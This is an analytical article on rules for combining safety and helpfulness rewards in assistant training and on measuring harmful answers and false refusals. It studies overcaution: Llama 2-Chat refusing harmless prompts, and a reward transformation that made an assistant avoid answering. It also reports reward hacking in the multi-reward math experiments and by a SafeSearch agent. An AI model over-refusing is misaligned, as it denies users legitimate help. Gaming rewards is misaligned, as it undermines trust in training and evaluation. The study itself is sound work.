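C still ranks first when each score is whitened over the five answers before adding, but B moves from fourth place to second, ahead of both refusals. B rises because the helpfulness scores vary less than the safety scores, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 0.40. Whitening divides each score by its own standard deviation, so a given difference in helpfulness counts 3.4 times as much relative to safety as it did in the plain sum. This has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the safety weight from 1 to 0.30.

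This matters more in GRPO-style training than in best-of-K selection, which uses only the top-scoring answer. The whitened sums in the table are the advantages that GDPO would compute before its batch step. B has a positive advantage and both refusals have negative ones, so training would make an insulting answer more likely and refusals less likely. With the plain sum, GRPO's advantages would be −0.96 for B, 0.94 for C and 0.80 for D, so training would discourage the insults but encourage a refusal almost as strongly as the gentler jokes.

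*What Broke & Why* advises developers to check how much each reward contributes, not just its coefficient. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, describes a training collapse that ended when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

Whitened scores also depend on which other answers are in the group. Without A, the whitened sums would be −0.10 for B and −0.05 for D, which would put the refusal ahead of the insult. Removing A would not change the order of the other four answers under any other rule in the table.

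### The weight at which the winner changes

For the constraint rule, let an answer's cost be 0.5 minus its safety score, so that answers scoring below 0.5 count as unsafe. The reward is then

helpfulness − λ × (0.5 − safety)

The break-even points are 0.18 / 0.73 = 0.25 for B and C, and 0.07 / 0.03 = 2.33 for C and D. B wins below 0.25, C between 0.25 and 2.33, and D above 2.33. A weighted sum has the same break-even points, because the 0.5 adds the same amount to every answer's score.

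The 0.5 does matter when training adjusts λ to meet a limit on average cost. Suppose the limit is zero, there is no KL penalty and the policy can write only these five answers. The most helpful mixture that meets the limit is 56% B and 44% C. λ settles at 0.25, where B and C have the same combined score, and the policy meets the limit even though more than half its answers are insulting.

Counting only positive costs, as RePO does, removes this problem. B then loses to C at any λ above 0.56, and D never wins, because a refusal gets no extra credit for being slightly safer than C. For this request, a badly chosen λ does the least harm under this version of the rule, which still selects the gentler jokes even when λ is far too high.

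The scale of the scores also affects which safety weights make C win. If the developer adds logits instead of scores between 0 and 1, D has the highest equal-weight sum. In logits, D's lead over C in safety grows from 0.03 to 0.44, which is more than C's lead of 0.28 in helpfulness. On that scale, C wins only if the safety weight is between 0.19 and 0.65.

### How much error each rule tolerates

Safety models make mistakes, so the next table shows how wrong a safety score has to be before the winner changes. It changes one safety score at a time and leaves everything else as Meta published it. B's actual safety score is 0.18 and C's is 0.91.

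| Rule | B wins if its safety score rises to about | C loses if its safety score falls to about |
|---|---|---|
| Gate at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20, to D |
| Gate at 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41, to D |
| Sum of whitened scores | 0.35 | 0.76, to B |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.80, to D |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.73 | 0.87, to D |

(The limits for the gate at 0.50 are below 0.50 because a failed answer keeps its safety score. If B scored 0.49, it would fail the gate and still beat C's 0.48.)

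The plain sum and the product tolerate a large overestimate of the safety of B, the insult, but a small underestimate of C's safety makes the refusal win. The user then misses some jokes, but nobody is harmed. Errors about C barely affect the gate at 0.20, but overestimating B's safety by 0.02 is enough for the gate to reward the insult.

The sum's tolerance depends on B being only moderately helpful. If B's helpfulness score were 0.98, B would win at a safety score of 0.41 under the sum and 0.45 under the product. The gate at 0.50 would still have a limit of 0.48.

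### From ranking answers to training

Five answers to one request are a very small sample. *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, makes the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. The researchers sampled five responses to each of 369 prompts, dropped a few badly formatted ones and used each of four rules to select the best quarter of the remaining 1,829. The linear sum selected 11 responses that met the paper's definition of a critical failure, and the other three rules selected none. The responses selected by a gated rule had the highest average scores for strategy and outcome.

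Even a large offline comparison covers only answers that the policy already writes. During training, the policy may find new answers that exploit the rule. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested this with mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct answer. The other was easier to earn, either for an answer shorter than 200 tokens or, as a deliberate flaw, for a negative number as the final answer. Both rewards were 0 or 1. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts:

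| Training reward | Short answers, Qwen3 1.7B | Short answers, Qwen3 4B | Negative answers, Qwen3 1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal-weight sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Constraint with learned λ | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
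| Each reward normalized, then added | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

When short answers were rewarded, most of the rules led the model to guess in about nine tokens without working out the problem. The gate gave half a point for a correct answer, a full point for one that also earned the easier reward, and nothing for a wrong one. It kept most of the accuracy and shortened the 4B model's answers by 44%.

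When rewards are either 0 or 1, the lower reward equals the product, so the row for the lower reward is also evidence about multiplication. Both rules give 0 to a correct but long answer, so a model that can't yet be both correct and brief learns little from being correct. The gate gives that answer half a point, which rewards the model for being correct before it has learned to be brief.

Liu and colleagues similarly found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, training often favored the easier one regardless of the weights. They got better results by counting the easier reward only when the harder one passed a threshold.

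Safety is often the easier reward in assistant training, as the Qwen Team's guard-only experiment showed. A gate on safety does not by itself stop the drift toward refusal. Li and colleagues succeeded with a gate on the harder reward, but they did not test safety rewards, so their result doesn't directly apply to a gate on safety.

### Choosing a rule

For a clear prohibition, such as instructions for a weapon, the safety score should decide. The other rules can rank a harmful answer above a refusal, which the roast request doesn't show because its refusals are fairly helpful. Suppose two answers to one harmful request had the scores that Meta's models gave the Ponzi explanation (0.21 for safety, 0.98 for helpfulness) and the refusal to help cheat car buyers (0.95 and 0.20). The harmful answer would rank higher under both the equal-weight sum (1.19 to 1.15) and the product (0.21 to 0.19).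 It would also rank higher under a gate at 0.50, because it fails the gate and keeps its safety score of 0.21, while the refusal passes and gets its helpfulness score of 0.20.

Scoring such prompts on safety alone avoids this. A gate also works if every answer that fails it ranks below every answer that passes, and unlike safety-only scoring, it still rewards the more useful of two safe answers.

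For a borderline request like the roast, the rule should pick the most helpful of the safe answers. The product does this without a threshold, and a gate does it if the threshold is well above the scores of the bad answers. Ranking by safety alone works poorly, because it puts a refusal above the gentler jokes for a difference of only 0.03. The helpfulness model also has to give credit for a safe alternative, as Yuan and colleagues' model does. If it scored C no higher than D, the product would pick the refusal.

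A rule that penalizes refusals needs a further check, because C opens with "I can't satisfy your request", as D and E do. A detector that looks for such phrases would class all three as refusals. Under the Qwen Team's hybrid rule they would all get −5, and the assistant would have no reason to add the jokes.

When the safety model is unreliable, the best rule depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors are small and random, a sum or product is safer than a gate whose threshold is close to many answers' scores. If the model sometimes gives a dangerous answer a high safety score, none of these rules can correct it, and the developer has to retrain the model or add a second check. If it often gives harmless answers low scores, scoring on safety alone is the worst option. In Meta's pizza example, the assistant's refusal to go out for a slice has a safety score of 0.70 and a helpfulness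 score of 0.04. Scoring on safety alone ranks it second of six, ahead of four cheerful replies, while the sum and the product both rank it last.

### What to vary before committing to a rule

A developer can repeat this exercise on a few hundred prompts in a spreadsheet, before paying for any training. With the right answer marked for each prompt, as when choosing weights, the developer can change these quantities one at a time and count how often that answer still wins:

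- The gate's threshold. Among the examples Meta published, a threshold between 0.21 and 0.44 would fail the insults and the Ponzi explanation and pass the harmless pizza and dessert replies. These are only a handful of illustrations, so a real threshold needs far more data.
- The safety weight or λ. The range in which the right answer wins matters more than the best single value. For the roast, that range is wide on the original scale and much narrower on the logit scale.
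- The strength of the safety score in a product. Jiang and colleagues traced the balance between safety and helpfulness by multiplying the safety model's logits by a constant. For the roast, the product picks C at any multiplier above 0.17.
- The safety scores themselves. Adding random errors as large as the model's known errors shows how often the winner changes, and whether a harmful answer or a refusal takes its place.
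- The set of answers. Removing one answer at a time shows whether normalization makes the order of the others depend on it. Adding a bare refusal and a very helpful harmful answer to every harmful prompt tests for the reversal in the Ponzi example.

If two rules do about equally well, short training runs with each can show which one the policy learns to exploit.

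## Measuring harmful answers and false refusals

Comparing assistants trained under different rules is only useful if the test detects both harmful answers and false refusals. A sound test needs:

- Harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that look dangerous, with separate results for each.
- A judge other than the reward models that trained the assistant.
- A measure of how severe the harmful answers are, as well as how common.
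- A control run in which only the combination rule differs.

### Three sets of prompts

If a test contains only harmful requests, an assistant can get a perfect score by doing nothing. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that operate software tools, pairs each harmful request with a legitimate one, such as a request to pay a bribe with a request to pay an authorized invoice. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 took a harmful action in these pairs. But Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks and Claude Haiku only 61, so some of Haiku's good safety record may reflect tasks it would not or could not do. Across all models, the model completed the legitimate task in 2,733 pairs, and in 271 of those (9.9%) it also took the harmful action.

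Harmless prompts that look dangerous have the opposite weakness, because an assistant that complies with everything gets a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 such prompts and 200 harmful counterparts that change as few words as possible. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Ordinary prompts are still needed to measure how often a typical user will be refused, because dangerous-looking ones are rare in everyday use.

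Tests also differ in how they count an answer that declines part of a request but offers something useful. Röttger and colleagues count an answer as a full refusal if it only suggests alternatives. *FalseReject* (2025) has a separate category for answers that avoid harmful content but still engage with the request, and counts them as successes on both harmful and harmless prompts. The same answer can fail one test and pass the other. This matters for assistants trained to offer safe alternatives, such as GPT-5, so developers should report full refusals, partial answers and full answers separately.

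### Judges and severity

The reward models used in training are unreliable for evaluating the finished assistant, because it may have learned to exploit their mistakes, as the SafeSearch agent apparently did. A separate judge avoids this problem, but its judgments also need checking.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge to label answers as harmful or not, and a person labeled a sample of them as a check. The two agreed on 86.0% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with GPT-4o more often, on 92.1% and 89.8%, but the models may share some errors, so agreement among them can't replace the human check. Claude also rejudged 125 answers from GPT-4.1, because GPT-4o might be lenient toward another OpenAI model, and agreed with GPT-4o on 98.4% of them.

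The choice of judge seems to affect measurements of harmful answers more than measurements of false refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models using two judges from different model families. The judges' measurements of false refusals were very similar, but their judgments of harmful answers varied substantially.

Severity needs its own measure because a model can fail rarely but badly. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports both:

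| Model | Prompts failed | Average severity of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | 2.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 2.79 |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed a third as often as GPT-5.5, but its failures were more severe on average. Average severity can mislead because it can rise even as an assistant becomes safer. If eight failures have a severity of 2 and two have a severity of 5, the average is 2.6, and fixing the eight milder ones raises it to 5. A better measure is the share of all prompts that produce a failure above a stated severity. Claude Fable 5, for example, had no failures with a severity of 4 or more.

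### Llama 2-Chat's results in 2023

Meta's main safety test of Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of Llama 2, used 1,351 adversarial single prompts and 623 longer adversarial conversations. Three raters graded each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. Touvron and colleagues show the violation rates in a bar chart without exact figures, and describe them as low at every model size and comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models. They caution that the raters applied content standards that probably favored Meta's models.

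The violation rate alone isn't enough to judge a model. Falcon, one of the open models, had a rate similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its average grade was only 3.88, compared with 4.45 for Llama 2-Chat. Falcon's answers were usually one or two sentences long, which made them less likely to contain unsafe content but also less helpful.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports independent harmful-answer rates for Llama 2-Chat of 13.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 14.6% for the 13-billion one and 12.3% for the 70-billion one, so size made little difference. The same comparison lists much lower rates for the largest model on other tests, including 2.8% on HarmBench and 0% on StrongREJECT, so a harmful-answer rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

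Meta also used ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, with a classifier that detects toxic text. The share of toxic answers fell to almost nothing after fine-tuning:

| Model size | Pretrained Llama 2 | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |

These figures don't distinguish a thoughtful answer from a refusal, since neither is toxic. Al Hasan and Biswas later measured both harmful answers and false refusals on ToxiGen. The smallest Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to less than 0.12% of the toxic prompts but refused 6.62% of the harmless ones.

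Meta did use a classifier to measure false refusals on two other sets of prompts, testing versions of the assistant trained with different amounts of safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false-refusal rate ranged from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts written to look adversarial, it ranged from 15% to 27%. More safety data increased both rates.

Both results can be true of the same assistant. Suppose one request in 200 looks dangerous but is harmless. An assistant that refuses 27% of those requests and 0.05% of the others would wrongly refuse about one request in 540 overall. Most users would rarely notice, but someone who regularly works on such topics would be refused often.

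### How an average hid the refusals

Meta scored these versions of the assistant with its own reward models. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, which suggests that the added data did not make the assistant less helpful. However, the replies to Meta's pizza request show an effect that these averages do not reflect.

| Safety data used | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
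|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Accepts | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 1% | Accepts | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10% | Accepts | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | Accepts | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | Accepts | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | Declines, objects to the word "abomination" | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The helpfulness model correctly scored the last reply 0.80 points lower than the first version, but such failures were too rare to change the average much. Meta's percentages imply about 16,000 ordinary prompts, so if each of the eight false refusals lost 0.80 points, the average would fall by only 0.0004. On the 210 borderline prompts, the same loss per refusal would lower the average by about 0.10 if false refusals rose from 15% to 27%.

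False refusals can raise the average safety score, since declining the pizza invitation scored higher for safety than most of the acceptances. A developer who looked only at the two averages could see the safety score rise and the helpfulness score hold steady while the assistant learned to refuse harmless requests.

### Llama 2-Chat on XSTest

Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with and without Meta's original system prompt, which asked for answers free of harmful, unethical or dangerous content. They labeled every answer by hand. A partial refusal both refuses and complies, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass it. The last column shows how often each model fully complied with the 200 harmful prompts.

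| Model | Harmless, full refusal | Harmless, partial refusal | Harmful, full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, with system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat, without | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

With its system prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully or partly refused nearly 60% of the harmless requests. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a safe context, such as a video game, and partly refused the other one. It fully refused only three of 25 questions about public figures and institutions.

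Röttger and colleagues think the false refusals probably happen because the models overreact to particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse any request containing the word. They could not verify this because Meta had not published the training data. GPT-4's results show that a model can refuse nearly all the harmful prompts without refusing so many safe ones.

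The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the labeling method. For Llama 2-Chat with its system prompt, the combined rate was 59.6% with hand labels, 48.4% with a search for phrases such as "I cannot", and 36.0% with GPT-4 as the judge. The phrase search counted GPT-4's sympathetic answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". All three methods ranked Llama 2-Chat with its system prompt as the most likely to refuse, so automatic labels may be good enough for ranking models even when the rates are wrong.

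XSTest consists of short English questions without follow-ups. A poor result reveals a specific weakness, but an assistant that does well may still handle longer conversations or specialist topics badly.

### False refusals in newer models

Newer assistants differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts. Each set of three prompts kept the task similar but varied the target protein, which was benign, borderline or dual-use (potentially useful for both research and harm). Full refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. No judge came from a company whose models were in the main test.

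Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms, to measure how well models distinguished levels of risk. A model's overall refusal rate was a poor guide to this ability. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. Half of the 18 leading models hedged but still helped on dual-use prompts, which a count of refusals would miss.

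A high J doesn't prove that a model refuses the right prompts. For example, one dual-use prompt is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward an antidote. Refusing it would raise the model's J but might obstruct useful research.

Refusal rates show no steady trend from older models to newer ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found far fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which gave models personas from different social groups, false refusals fell in later Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2. Al Hasan and Biswas found little change on ToxiGen, where false refusals went from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 8.61% in Llama 3.1.

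It is also unclear whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between false refusals and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). Four of their models illustrate this on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
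| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

By contrast, according to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench's developers found across 32 models that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. A sample of only 21 models can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Still, Qwen2.5 did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a high rate of false refusals is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety on this test.

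### Why Llama 2-Chat refused so much

Llama 2-Chat's refusals could have come from its safety demonstrations, context distillation, system prompt, reward models or combination rule. The evidence is clearest for the system prompt, because Röttger and colleagues changed only that. Removing it cut full refusals of harmless prompts from 95 to 35 out of 250. Meta later stopped recommending the system prompt, partly in response to the study's early results.

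The remaining refusals came from training, but several parts of training could have caused them. Meta first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand safety demonstrations written by annotators. Such demonstrations can cause false refusals without any reward model, as happened in the imitation stage of Adaptive Safe Context Learning. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers tried to reduce false refusals by changing how the example answers refuse, which barely affected the models' general abilities.

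Context distillation may also cause false refusals. Meta found that using it on ordinary prompts led to more of them, so it limited the method to adversarial prompts. In one published error, a user asked why people thought they liked fried chicken, and the assistant lectured them about stereotypes instead of suggesting reasons.

Meta's test with different amounts of safety data doesn't isolate the effect of the combination rule either, because the six versions didn't differ in how the two scores were combined. Meta made them by fine-tuning the pretrained model with its supervised recipe. Meta also compared two assistants from the reinforcement learning stage, one trained with adversarial prompts and one without. Training with the prompts raised safety scores and left the distribution of helpfulness scores about the same. This comparison tests the effect of the prompts rather than the combination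 rule, and the scores again came from Meta's reward models.

Refusals are even harder to attribute to a model's training when the model is part of a commercial service, because the company may filter requests before the model answers. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the full refusals from Anthropic's models in their test carried the same safety-policy code, which they interpret as a sign that the refusals came from Anthropic's service rather than from the models. If so, the refusal rate is weak evidence of how Anthropic trained the models.

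### Experiments that change only the rule

Wang and colleagues compared log-sigmoids with a weighted sum, keeping the reward models and starting model the same, but they did not measure false refusals.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The baseline added the helpfulness and safety scores. The new rule changed the safety score r before adding it:

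- ln(r + 1), if r is above 0
- 2r, otherwise

The rule changes a safety score of 3 to 1.39 and a score of −3 to −6, so it penalizes unsafe answers more heavily and gives less credit for making safe answers safer. A larger Gemma model compared the resulting assistants with the baseline. The table also includes versions with only one of the two changes. The percentages are calculated from the published win and tie rates, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

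| Change to the safety score | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 34% | 11% | 42% | 39% |
| Only the logarithm for positive scores | 16% | 2% | 4% | 51% |
| Only the doubling of negative scores | 31% | 17% | 50% | 34% |

With only the logarithm, the assistant avoided answering so often that it lost about half of the helpfulness comparisons and won almost none. This suggests that a small change to the rule can make the assistant overcautious even with the same reward models. But the result is puzzling, because this version never rewards extra safety more strongly than the plain sum does. An unstable training run could also explain it. Repeating the runs would show whether the effect is real.

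The baseline was also weak. It attached a medical disclaimer to an answer about hot dog toppings. The researchers tuned the new rule's settings but did not try other weights for the sum, and giving safety more weight might have achieved some of the same improvement. They also did not use a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the experiment doesn't provide a false-refusal rate.

Dai and colleagues compared a learned safety weight with seven fixed ones but did not measure false refusals. Sun and colleagues varied only the weights of three parts of their safety reward and found that equal weights gave the safest answers on two sets of harmful prompts. OpenAI's work on Rule Based Rewards measured both harmful answers and false refusals while changing the weights, but always added the weighted scores. The Qwen3Guard experiment also measured refusals, but it compared a reward that included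 helpfulness with one that did not.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that false refusals on XSTest fell from 14.40% to 1.20% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers changed the reward and the regularization at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward alone.

None of these experiments compares Llama 2's rule with an alternative while keeping everything else the same and measuring both failures. It is therefore unknown how much the rule contributed to Llama 2-Chat's low rate of harmful answers or its many false refusals.

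### A control run for the combination rule

A developer could fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment:

1. Start every run from the same assistant, with the same frozen reward models, training prompts and system prompt. The starting point matters because Li and colleagues calculated that, in a small model trained with GRPO, the same weighted sum could settle on different answers from different starting policies.
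2. Give each rule the same number of attempts to find good settings. Otherwise, the comparison may only show which rule the developer tuned more carefully.
3. Train each final version several times with different random seeds.
4. Compare versions that have moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Without this step, one rule may look safer only because it changed the assistant more.
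5. Test all versions on the three sets of prompts with an independent judge, and have people check a sample of its decisions.
6. Compare false refusals between versions with similar rates and severity of harmful answers.

The borderline set must be large enough to detect realistic differences. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-refusal rate of 5% from one of 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,060 prompts per assistant if the two sets of results are independent. Using the same prompts for both assistants usually reduces that number. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are enough to reveal a problem as large as Llama 2-Chat's, but too few to reliably distinguish two combination rules with similar false-refusal rates.
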